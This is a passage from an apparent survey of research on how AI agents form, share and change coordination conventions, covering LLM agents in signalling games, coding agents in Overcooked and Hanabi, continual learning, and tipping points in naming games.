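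### Opposite meanings that both seemed natural

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of agent. A text agent receives the rules, its role and the history of the game, and chooses one action at a time. A code agent receives only the rules and writes a program for both roles in a single attempt. The researchers told both kinds of agent that their partners would be independent and asked them to aim for high cross-play scores.

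The main tests used nine small games, each isolating one problem, such as finding a safe fallback or deciding who goes first through a narrow tunnel. The tunnel game is based on a video of two Waymo cars that got stuck because each tried to let the other pass. The researchers paired text agents with copies of themselves in all nine games, and with other models in Cat and Dog and two others. They paired each code agent's program with itself, with other programs from the same model and with programs from different models.

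In one game of Cat and Dog, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was inherently preferable and that removing the wall was safe, but it still settled on "on means cat" as the usual way to match the options. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 called "on means dog" the natural convention and did not mention ending the game.

The table gives the code agents' average scores in Cat and Dog. Each model wrote six programs, so the middle column is based on only three pairs per model.

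| Model | Program with itself | Two programs from the same model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 each had a consistent convention, so their programs coordinated with others from the same model but not with those from other models. Programs from Claude Opus 4.5 mostly clashed even with one another. Many programs matched the options by order but used different orders. Some put "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", so "on" meant "cat". Others put "off" first because they treated it as 0 and "on" as 1, so "off" meant "cat".

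Some text agents also gave the same signal for both animals, so Bob could not tell which one Alice had seen. When Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast and two other models turned on the light whichever animal they saw. This is probably because each prompt shows Alice only one animal. An agent that sees a cat can decide that a light obviously means a cat, then decide on another occasion that it means a dog. A code agent has to write down what to do for each animal, so it is less likely to contradict itself. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 with a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50, mainly because it removed the wall about three quarters of the time.

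### Changing the words and adding reasoning

Rewording the game changed the agents' choices, so they were not reasoning only from the payoffs. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", GPT models removed the wall more often, while two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, did so less often. Qwen3-14B ended the game more often instead, and translating the description into German strengthened this tendency. Translation can also undermine a convention based on alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German, so two agents that read the same game in different languages could apply the same ordering rule and still disagree.

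The researchers also told agents that their partner was an identical copy. An agent with a stable idea of the natural convention could then have used the light and scored 10. GPT-5.2 acted as if it shared a convention with its copy, but it had none. It removed the wall only 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and turned on the light for both animals.

Increasing reasoning effort had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to assume a shared convention that didn't exist. Three newer models removed the wall more often as effort rose, but the size of the increase varied widely.

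| Model | Removed the wall, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Newer or larger models were not always better. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2. Qwen3-14B found the best policy in the original game, but Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which has around a trillion parameters, did not. Qwen3-14B's choices became much worse when the researchers turned reasoning off.

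### When a shared reading helps

An arbitrary convention is useful if every model arrives at the same one. In a small card game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player can use action A or C to signal whether it holds card 1 or card 2. Either way of matching actions to cards can earn 10 points, while a safe action earns 8. Code agents from different models nearly all matched A with 1 and C with 2, and averaged 9.53 points, compared with the 8 that a method rejecting all arbitrary conventions would have earned.

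The original Tiny Hanabi has different payoffs, and only the reverse code, A for 2 and C for 1, can always earn 10. Some programs followed the payoffs and others kept to the familiar order, so pairs from different models averaged 6.48, less than the safe payoff of 8. In another test, one lever had a slightly higher payoff than the rest and a different lever carried a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the one with the higher payoff. Meaningful labels thus gave agents another way to coordinate, but this did harm when their partners relied on payoffs.

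### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues proposed that developers give their agents the same short text on how to coordinate, which they call a coordination-friendly definition. It resembles the shared learning rule in zero-shot coordination, except that developers put it in a prompt instead of a training program. Their handwritten version tells an agent to reject a plan if an equivalent signalling code could replace its own, or if two symmetric players could swap their roles in it. This is close to Other-Play's test of whether a policy survives relabelling, but stated in words.

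With the principles, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 both removed the wall in Cat and Dog when they played as text agents, and they scored 5 every time. The average score for programs from different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46. The researchers also compared the principles with worked examples of good coordination in three other games, using four text agents in all sixteen pairings. The average score was 3.3 with neither, 4.3 with the examples and 5.0 with the principles. Each pairing played only five games, so the benefit of the examples is uncertain, but every pairing scored exactly 5 with the principles.

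The principles reduced the rate of serious failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. For code agents, they helped mainly in Cat and Dog and in the game with the red arrow. They also made some results worse. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, where players can learn what a signal means from earlier rounds, Grok 4.1 Fast's score with a copy of itself fell from 95.8 out of 100 to 50, because with the principles it gave up points for the safe option in every round. In a game about crossing a fragile bridge, the principles left some pairs stuck, with each agent waiting for the other to go first. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, they lowered the average score for programs from different models from 9.53 to 7.10 by discouraging a convention that had worked.

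The researchers then automated the search for better principles. A language model proposed edits to the text, and each version's score depended on how well programs revised to follow it worked together in two games. The search produced a single sentence favouring actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It helped Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent more than the handwritten version did, and brought modest gains for programs from different models. The sentence names no specific convention, such as "on means cat", although naming one could also have raised its score. It therefore fits the proposal by Treutlein and colleagues that developers should share high-level ideas but not detailed rules.

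### Agents that test their own programs

Chirra and colleagues gave newer models more opportunity to improve their work. Each coding agent had up to two hours to write a program, run it with a copy of itself and revise it. They told the agent to write a program that would do well with independently written partners, but it could measure the program's performance only in self-play. The agent had no access to the internet, the simulator's source code or other runs. They also worded the prompt differently for each run, so that programs could not become compatible by relying on the wording.

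Self-play tests whether an agent's program can do the task, but not whether an unfamiliar partner would understand it. Some agents addressed this by writing their own test partners. Claude Fable 5.1, working on a kitchen in OvercookedV2, wrote partners that used other signalling codes and found that some could not read its signal. It revised its program to try a different signal if the partner left the pot empty or started the wrong dish, then checked that partners who were just slow did not trigger the change.

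Other programs also learned about their partners during play. In one, a cook considered 17 explanations of what its partner's position and direction might mean and updated their probabilities after each delivery. In another, the partner who knew the recipe recorded which ingredient the cook added after each signal, then reused the signals that had worked. Both programs formed conventions during play, which earlier methods had failed to do in the test-time kitchens.

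The table gives average scores for six programs per model, with self-play first and cross-play second. The second column gives the best cross-play score of any earlier method in the comparison.

| Task | Earlier methods | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OvercookedV2, grounded, simple | 46 | 139 / 130 | 138 / 137 | 134 / 134 |
| OvercookedV2, test-time, simple | 7 | 172 / 168 | 161 / 155 | 174 / 172 |
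| OvercookedV2, test-time, wide | 23 | 209 / 120 | 214 / 177 | 231 / 218 |
| OvercookedV2, demo cook, simple | 112 | 198 / 197 | 198 / 191 | 200 / 196 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, perfect memory | 4.8 | 6.0 / 5.6 | 7.5 / 7.3 | 7.0 / 7.0 |
| Yokai, 9 cards, imperfect memory | 0.3 | 5.2 / 5.2 | 6.3 / 6.5 | 7.1 / 6.9 |
| Yokai, 16 cards, perfect memory | 0.0 | 6.1 / 4.2 | 8.2 / 8.0 | 8.4 / 8.0 |

Most of the gaps between self-play and cross-play scores are small. The largest is for Claude Opus 5 in the wide test-time kitchen, where its programs scored 209 when paired with themselves and 120 when paired with one another. That 120 is still about five times the best earlier result. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar strength, had a much smaller gap in the same kitchen, scoring 214 in self-play and 202 in cross-play.

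Programs written by different models also worked together. In every OvercookedV2 and Yokai task, their cross-play scores were higher than the best earlier scores for agents trained by a single method. Astra and Fable were the most successful pairing. Weaker models did much worse, and GPT-5.6 Luna had an average cross-play score of only 4 in the wide test-time kitchen.

The instruction to work with strangers mattered. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked the same models to maximise self-play, the more capable models developed larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. Their greater ability made them better at exploiting private conventions under this instruction, and also better at avoiding them when asked to work with strangers.

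### Conventions that people have written down

One community of Hanabi players, H-Group, publishes its conventions online. Suppose the red, green and blue 4s are playable, but the yellow and purple 4s are not. A player tells a partner that one of the partner's cards is a 4, as a signal to play it. Taken literally, the clue fits a 4 of any colour, but under the H-Group conventions the partner can infer that the card is red, green or blue.

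Fukushima and Puphal (2026) found in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* that agents trained without human data may never discover some of these conventions. They calculated how often each play would fail if hints had only their literal meaning, then compared this with how often it did fail. People sometimes hint about one card to get a partner to play another. After colour hints of this kind, people's plays failed 61 percentage points less often than calculated, compared with 14 points for Off-Belief Learning agents at level 5.

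Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents the H-Group's beginner documentation (Level 1) and asked them to write programs that followed it. They tested the programs with agents that imitate human players and with the Will-Hanabi bot, a community-built program that follows the same conventions.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With imitators of people | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
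| High entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no documentation | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with documentation | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no documentation | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with documentation | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid, using Astra's programs | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
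| Hybrid, using Fable's programs | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

Agents trained with high entropy are almost perfectly compatible with one another but score only 4.41 with the bot. With the documentation, Fable's programs came close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The documentation had no clear effect on scores with the agents that imitate people, perhaps because the players they imitate did not follow Level 1.

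Weaker models could not use the documentation. When GPT-5.6 Luna received it, its self-play score fell from 13.82 to 1.54. Four leading models were also better at recalling the conventions than at applying them. In a quiz without the documentation, they earned 83% to 89% of the points for recall but only 42% to 75% on worked examples.

The documentation also helped agents learn a move called the finesse in three-player games. One player hints at another's card to signal that the player in between should play a connecting card that no one has hinted at. Astra's programs completed 32% of the available finesses with the documentation and none without it, while the bot completed 48%.

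### Training a network towards a written program

In Hanabi self-play, the coding agents' programs in the table above scored 2.7 to 4.8 points below the networks trained with high entropy. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write code that keeps track of beliefs over a long game. A recurrent network can learn to do this from billions of steps of play, but it cannot learn a convention by reading about it. Their hybrid method combines the two by training a network to minimise

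self-play loss + λ × the average of −log π(a*|h)

h is everything the player has observed so far, a* is the action the program would take, and π is the network's policy. The second term is small when the network gives the program's action a high probability. The weight λ was 0.2, and the self-play part used the high-entropy method.

The program therefore acts like the frozen anchor in spiced self-play, except that its conventions come from written rules instead of recordings. The mathematics is also the same, since the divergence D(τ‖π) that spiced self-play penalises equals −log π(a*|h) when the anchor always chooses a single action a*.

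The hybrids nearly matched the best networks in self-play and cross-play, and had the highest scores with both kinds of test partner. They scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than the bot does with itself, probably because they play better within the same conventions. The hybrids' advantage depended on the number of players. In five-player games with the bot, Astra's own programs averaged 20.91, higher than the 20.03 averaged by the hybrid based on them.

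### Why the results differ

The two studies differ in their models, methods and games. To separate the effect of newer models from that of repeated testing, Chirra and colleagues also had three models write programs in a single attempt, as in the first study. They did this for ten tasks, and the table shows cross-play scores for two of them.

| Model | Test-time kitchen, simple: one attempt | After testing | Yokai, 9 cards, perfect memory: one attempt | After testing |
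|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 155 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 119 | 155 | 5.7 | 7.3 |

Model strength and testing both contributed. In a single attempt, Astra scored higher in cross-play than the best reinforcement learning method in nine of the ten tasks, so a strong model didn't need testing in most cases. Testing and revision improved on the single attempt in 25 of 30 combinations of model and task, but the weakest model's scores stayed low in both tasks shown here. None of the models that wrote programs in the first study took part, so the comparison doesn't show how much testing would have helped them.

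Neither study tested the effect of the games themselves, which may be considerable. GPT-5.6 Sol used the light in about nine out of ten games of Cat and Dog, yet its single-attempt programs for the simple grounded kitchen scored 130 in both self-play and cross-play. That kitchen also offers a choice between an arbitrary signal and a costly message with a clear meaning. A correct delivery earns 20 points, a wrong one loses 20, and showing the recipe costs 5. If each delivery needs one message, a signal is better only when

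20c − 20(1 − c) > 20 − 5

which requires c to be above 7/8, compared with 3/4 in Cat and Dog. The safe choice is therefore relatively cheaper in the kitchen. Sol also acted as a text agent in Cat and Dog but wrote programs for the kitchen, so the game is not the only difference.

OvercookedV2 and Yokai also last long enough for a program to learn from its partner's behaviour, whereas Cat and Dog allows one signal and one guess. But even in the ten-round version, the older models' programs averaged 25 when paired with other models' programs, half of what the safe option guarantees. One model matched signals to answers in the order of the prompt, another used alphabetical order, and a third used the signal to show whether the answer had changed since the last round.

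Chirra and colleagues partly tested whether the models already knew the benchmarks. Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens. The Claude models named all six, but no model could reproduce a layout exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, and programs by Astra, Fable and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 64 to 69 in cross-play in one and 73 to 77 in the other, compared with 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play training. Memorised solutions therefore cannot explain most of the success.

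These tests do not rule out subtler effects of shared training text. Two models may write compatible programs for an unfamiliar kitchen because they have learned similar programming habits or ideas about teamwork. In Hanabi, Fable scored 14.87 with the Will-Hanabi bot even without the documentation, almost three times the score of Off-Belief Learning. The bot's conventions are public and Fable could recall most of them, so this part of its success probably comes from text. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the contribution of such knowledge, and note that when people coordinate with strangers, they also rely on a shared understanding of what actions mean.

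## Changing a convention once it is established

A coding agent can adopt a new convention by reading about it. Change is harder for a trained network because its conventions are held in its weights and its partners rely on them. It can happen in three ways. An agent with fixed weights may switch conventions during an episode in response to its partner. Developers may further train one agent or all of them. Or part of a population may keep to a different convention until the rest follow.

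### What a frozen policy can change

A frozen policy, whose weights no longer change, can still respond to what its partner does, but only in ways it learned during training. Two drivers that have always kept left together have hardly ever met an oncoming car that kept right, so they have never had a reason to learn how to respond to one.

Training can also produce agents that adapt to a partner once but not again. In the 20-round game from the section on training partners, matching on A scores 2 points, matching on B scores 1, and each training partner plays the same action throughout. Consider two agents that both open with A. The first then copies its partner's previous move in every round, while the second copies its partner's first move in round two and repeats that action for the rest of the episode. If half the training partners play A and half play B, both agents average 29.5 points,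 so training favours neither. With a new partner that plays B for ten rounds and then A for ten, the first agent scores 27 points and the second scores 9.

Developers who want an agent to follow a change of convention therefore need to train it with partners that change during an episode. Variety between episodes may not be enough. Köster and colleagues varied the mix of tastes between episodes, but their berry-planting agents still did not learn to switch colours.

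### How long retraining takes

If a frozen policy cannot adapt to a partner, developers can let its weights change again. In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured how much extra training Hanabi agents need with an unfamiliar partner. They took agents trained by self-play, Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning, paired each with five partners, and continued training the agent while its partners' policies stayed fixed. The study therefore measures how quickly the agents retrain, and only the scores at the very start show how well the frozen policies played with these partners.

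The main measure is adaptation regret, which adds up the points a learner misses while it adjusts. Over T games with one partner, it equals

25T − the sum of the scores in those games

because 25 is the maximum score in Hanabi. A learner that scores 5 in each of its first 1,000 games and 20 in each of the next 1,000 has a regret of 25,000. One that scores 15 throughout has a regret of 20,000, although it ends up playing worse. For this reason, the researchers also compared scores at several points during adaptation.

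Agents needed millions of games to adapt to partners trained by a different method. Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning coordinate very well with one another, but they had no clear advantage at the start of adaptation. With the most varied set of partners, they began at the same score as agents trained by independent Q-learning, a simple method in which each agent treats its partner as part of the environment. The Q-learning agents were ahead after 20,000 steps of adaptation, and the Off-Belief Learning agents overtook them only after about 200,000. Adding Other-Play to two self-play methods made their agents worse at adapting.

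Some settings helped, such as updating the network more often per game. But even with careful tuning, no method adapted well in fewer than thousands of games. None of the agents had been trained to adapt quickly, so these numbers are not a limit on what networks can do. Nekoei and colleagues suggest borrowing techniques from single-agent research that train an agent to learn quickly.

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) sets a related task. Developers use its small sample of data to prepare an agent to play Hanabi with partners that stand in for people. Those partners also keep their behaviour fixed. In both cases only the newcomer adapts, so it joins the existing convention and leaves it unchanged.

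### Why one agent cannot change a convention alone

Suppose a group matches on A for 1 point, although matching on B would pay 2. A developer retrains one agent while its partners keep playing A. If the agent plays B with probability x, its average reward is

1 − x

Every move towards B lowers this reward, however much B is worth, so training pushes the agent back to A, just as a lone stag hunter goes back to hunting hare. B becomes the better choice once the share of partners playing it exceeds a/(a + b), the threshold from the section on how agents settle on a convention. With a = 1 and b = 2, the threshold is 1/3.

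Retraining the whole group together doesn't automatically solve the problem. If every agent plays B with probability x, the average score is

(1 − x)² + 2x²

| Probability of playing B | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |

The group has to get through a period of mismatches before the change increases its reward, and a method that only takes small steps towards higher reward will return to the old convention. Developers can avoid this period by replacing every agent's policy simultaneously. They can also get the group through it with a temporary bonus for playing B. In this example, a bonus of more than 1 point makes B the better choice even when no partner plays it, and developers can withdraw the bonus once more than a third of the group's choices are B.

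### Forgetting the old convention

An agent that learns a new partner's convention may lose the one it had. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues studied this in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning* (2021), using a benchmark called Lifelong Hanabi. They trained more than 100 agents by self-play, then picked one as the learner and trained it with five of the others in turn. The partners had been trained with a range of methods and had low cross-play scores with one another, so each required the learner to play differently.

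The table shows results for the harder of two versions. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect Hanabi score. Forgetting is the learner's best earlier score with a partner minus its final score with that partner, averaged over its earlier partners. The last column gives the learner's average score after brief retraining with each partner. Adam and SGD are rules for updating a network's weights.

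| Training | Final average score | Forgetting | Average after brief retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One partner after another, Adam | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| One partner after another, SGD | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| With protection of important weights, Adam | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| With replay of old games, SGD | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| All partners at once, Adam | 0.70 | 0 | 0.77 |

With ordinary sequential training and Adam, the learner lost the equivalent of 15 points out of 25 with its earlier partners. Training with SGD and replaying old games nearly eliminated forgetting, but that learner may have had less to forget. Even when trained with all the partners at once, the learner reached only 0.50 with SGD, compared with 0.70 with Adam.

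Agents that learned from several partners with replay gained about 8 points with unfamiliar partners produced by a range of methods, reaching 16.32 out of 25, but their self-play score fell by about 3 points to 20.91. They had lost part of a private convention while becoming compatible with more partners.

All these partners were frozen. Nekoei and colleagues report from preliminary experiments that partners that are still learning are "extremely difficult" for current methods. When a whole group changes its convention, every agent faces such partners, because all the agents are adjusting to one another.

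More recent work has moved to longer sequences. Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025), in *MEAL*, trained teams on one generated Overcooked kitchen after another. In the June 2026 version, a score of 1 is what a single cook working as efficiently as possible would deliver. After ordinary sequential training in small kitchens, teams averaged 0.05 over all the kitchens they had trained in. Teams averaged 1.61 with a form of elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It minimises

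loss on the new task + λ × the sum of importance × (change in weight)²

where λ sets the strength of the protection.

Larger teams generally forgot more of what they had learned. In medium-sized kitchens, on a scale from 0 (no forgetting) to 1 (complete forgetting), single agents scored 0.13, pairs 0.06, teams of three 0.10, teams of four 0.82 and teams of five 0.69. Forgetting therefore did not rise with every added agent, although Tomilin and colleagues conclude that continual learning as a whole becomes harder with each one.

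A new kitchen changes the task as well as the best way to coordinate. Another of their experiments is closer to a change of convention because the kitchen stayed the same while the partner changed. One agent trained with eight frozen partners in turn, for 100 million steps each. The partners included simple scripts, planners and agents trained to be incompatible with one another. Without protection for important weights, the agent forgot sharply each time its partner changed. This protection helped a great deal, especially when the network also had a separate output for each partner. But the network needs the partner's identity to select the right output. These experiments supplied it with the task, whereas an agent in ordinary use would have to recognise its partner for itself.

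### Losing the ability to learn

Protecting an agent against forgetting can keep it from changing. Standard elastic weight consolidation adds a new penalty for every task, and these accumulate. Teams trained this way averaged 1.60 in sequences of 10 small kitchens but 0.23 in sequences of 100, because the network became too constrained to learn the later kitchens. A variant that gradually relaxes old penalties averaged 1.55 over 10 kitchens and 1.45 over 100. An agent that must keep every convention it has used may therefore be unable to learn the next one, and forgetting an old convention does no harm if all the agent's partners have stopped using it.

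Networks can also become worse at learning without any such penalty. Tomilin and colleagues tested for this effect, called loss of plasticity, by training teams on the same ten kitchens repeatedly. The share of inactive units in the network rose from 41% after one pass to 51% after ten. A measure of lost learning performance, set to 0 for the first pass, rose to 0.17 after three passes and 0.20 after ten. The loss was smaller than in earlier single-agent studies, which they tentatively attribute to the network's separate outputs for each kitchen.

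These networks had faced constant change, whereas an agent with an established convention may have practised the same routine for a long time. It isn't clear whether long repetition would damage an agent's ability to learn as much as constant change did. If so, a group could fail to adopt a better convention even after a developer had solved the problem of mismatches.

### New skills and new conventions in driving

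Retraining can be very fast when agents only need a new skill. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes. Most goals in the recordings lie ahead of the car, so the researchers altered 13 scenes to place the goals of 27 cars behind them. The drivers had reached every goal in the original scenes but reached only 53.5% in the altered ones. After at most 15 minutes of further self-play on those 13 scenes, they reached every goal there too.

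This shows a change in skill. A car that learns to make a U-turn benefits whether or not other cars can do the same, so the change doesn't depend on a minimum number of cars adopting it. All the cars also shared one policy, so any change in how they made room for each other reached every car at once. The result doesn't show whether the retrained drivers could still share a road with the originals. Pairing old and new drivers in ordinary scenes would test that. If each group drove well on its own but mixed traffic had more collisions, retraining would have changed a convention too.

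The drivers that Wang and colleagues moved from Singapore to Boston come closer, since their trained policy changed its convention from keeping left to keeping right. However, the new map favoured driving on the right, and all the cars changed together, so none had to overturn a convention that the surrounding traffic was still following.

### How populations of language models agree on a name

A convention can also change from within if some members of a population stop following it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested this with language model agents in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. They first let each population form a convention through the kind of naming game that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert later ran on networks.

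The names are again letters, the payoffs for matches and mismatches are the same as before, and agents adapt only through a record of recent interactions in their prompts. But here any two agents can meet, and the prompt doesn't mention a population or explain how partners are chosen. The researchers shuffle the list of letters for each agent every time, so agents can't coordinate by picking the first one.

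The main experiments used 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. Each population ran on a single model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1.

At first, most pairs failed to match and several names were about equally common. Then one name became dominant. All four models reached a shared name, and all except Llama 2 did so within 15 rounds, with time scaled to population size. Llama 3 agents also agreed on a name in a population of 200 and, in another test, when they could choose from all 26 letters.

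### A bias that appears only in the group

Populations settled on some names far more often than others, which shouldn't happen if the agents treated all names alike. This is possibly because individual agents already preferred those names. For example, when the list contained the whole alphabet, Llama 3 agents overwhelmingly chose "A" before they had any history, and their populations always settled on it.

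But populations also favoured particular names when individual agents did not. In the simplest test, the only names were Q and M. Agents with no history chose each about half the time, with no statistically significant preference in any of the four models. M became the convention in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet it did so in 26 of 40, which is weaker evidence, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

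The researchers traced the bias in Llama 3.1 by recording its choices after each possible history. After one interaction, an agent nearly always kept a name that had matched and switched from one that hadn't. Its choices were still balanced overall, with M chosen 48.7% of the time. The imbalance appeared in the third interaction, most clearly among agents that had failed twice:

- An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, chose M 85% of the time.
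- An agent with the opposite history, Q against M and then M against Q, chose Q only 45% of the time.

An agent that treated the names alike would have given the same figure in both cases. The share choosing M averaged 56% across the eight most likely histories. Agents then met M more often than Q and matched on it more often, which gave them still more reason to choose it. A test of a single agent without any history would not detect this bias.

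Rewording the prompt or replacing the letters with random strings did not remove the bias. In their supplement, Ashery and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 before it was fine-tuned to follow instructions. With a pair of names that the model initially chose about equally, the bias appeared by the second interaction, so fine-tuning cannot be the only cause. The strength of the bias depends on the pair of names. With F and J, Llama 3 populations chose F in 24 of 40 runs, which could easily be chance.

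### Overturning an established name

To test how firmly a convention holds, the researchers filled every agent's memory with successful matches on one name. They then made some agents a committed minority that always played the other name. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent interactions succeeded on the other name. For every model except Llama 3, the change had to happen within 30 rounds.

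The table shows the smallest number of committed agents that succeeded. The name M usually won when populations started without a history, so the researchers call it the strong convention and Q the weak one.

| Model | Population | Interactions remembered | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 3 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 5 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
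| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 5 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

For the three Llama models, overturning the strong convention took more committed agents. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. Individual agents occasionally tried M even after a run of successes with Q, and the bias towards M then moved the rest of the population to it. Claude showed no difference between the names, which fits its weaker preference for M.

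The models are not strictly comparable, because Llama 3 was tested with a larger population and a shorter memory. Its results also come from three runs per condition, compared with ten for the others. Most of the tests had a time limit, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time.

The reward is the same for matching on either name, so the tipping point given by a/(a + b) is 50%. Most measured values are lower, but Llama 2's is higher, at 67%. Llama 2 agents apparently kept using M even when most of their partners were playing Q. They may have misread their records, since Llama 2 was the only model that did poorly when asked how often a player in its record had chosen a name.

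### A tipping point among people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, had run a similar test with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, randomly paired participants saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Once a group had settled on a name, people working with the researchers all switched to a different one and kept typing it. The other participants could not tell who was working with the researchers.

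In five groups, this committed minority made up no more than 21% of the population. All five attempts failed, and on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the minority made up 25% to 31%, and every attempt succeeded, with 72% to 100% of the others adopting the new name. In one matched pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the minority that failed.

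The experiment used ten groups, so it can place the tipping point between 21% and 25% only for this particular game. Centola and colleagues say they don't expect 25% to be a universal value. Claude's 21% looks similar, but the tests defined success differently. In the human groups, the new name counted as a success if more than half of the uncommitted participants adopted it.

### Why short memories lower the threshold

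The 50% threshold assumes that agents know how common each name is. An agent that remembers only a few interactions may, by chance, have met mostly committed agents. It then switches to the new name, so other agents encounter that name more often.

We can write this as an equation. Let c be the committed share of the population and f the share of all choices that go to the new name. Suppose everyone else plays whichever name was more common in their last M interactions, and let g(f) be the chance that this is the new one. Then the next value of f is

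c + (1 − c) × g(f)

If agents remember five interactions and 25% of them are committed to the new name, the share using it (f) starts at 25%. The chance of meeting the new name at least three times in five is then 10%. If 10% of the other agents switch, f rises to 33%. This raises the chance to 20% and f to 40%. Further rounds raise f to 49% and then 61%, and the new name takes over. With a committed share of 10%, f rises only to about 11% and stays there.

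Longer memories make such accidents rarer. The table gives the share of committed agents needed to change the convention at each memory length. The values for 3 and 5 come from the equation, and those for 12 and 100 from simulations in the supplement to Centola and colleagues' study.

| Interactions remembered | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 100 | about 40% |
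| Unlimited | 50% |

Centola and colleagues estimated from people's choices that they relied on about their last 12 interactions, and the predicted tipping point of 24% agrees well with the experimental results. The decision rule correctly predicted about 80% of individual choices. An earlier model, in which agents pick at random among the names they remember, predicted a tipping point of only 10%, so the tipping point depends on how agents use their memories as well as how far back they remember.

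Random choices can lower the threshold even when memory is unlimited. Suppose uncommitted agents follow the majority 80% of the time and otherwise toss a coin. Before the convention changes, 10% of their choices already go to the new name. The committed share c then needs to satisfy

c + 0.1(1 − c) > 0.5

which requires only 44% instead of 50%.

The memory rule fits some of the language models. It predicts a committed minority of 11% for Llama 3, which needed 12.5% to overturn M, and 17% for Claude, which needed 21%. But it treats the two names alike, so it cannot explain why a single committed agent was enough to overturn Q in Llama 3, or why Llama 3.1 needed ten committed agents in one direction and none in the other. Those models behaved as if matching on M had a higher payoff. Unequal payoffs also have a large effect in the simulations by Centola and colleagues. With a memory of 12, if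 the new name's payoff is twice the old one's, a minority of less than 10% is enough, whereas the formula a/(a + b) gives 33%.

### What remains untested with trained policies

There is little direct evidence about how policies trained by reinforcement learning change an established convention. The Hanabi studies retrained one agent with frozen partners, the driving studies retrained all the cars together, and the tipping-point experiments used people or language models with a few interactions in memory. The percentages from the tipping-point experiments probably don't carry over to trained networks.

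A frozen network that never learned to switch will keep its convention however large the committed minority is. A network that is still learning may have a higher tipping point than people do, because each update to its weights is small and the effects of thousands of games add up, as if it had a very long memory. With equal payoffs, its tipping point should be close to 50%. Larger updates or more random exploration should lower it. These are predictions from the simple models above, and a network's real behaviour could differ, for example if it has lost some of its ability to learn.

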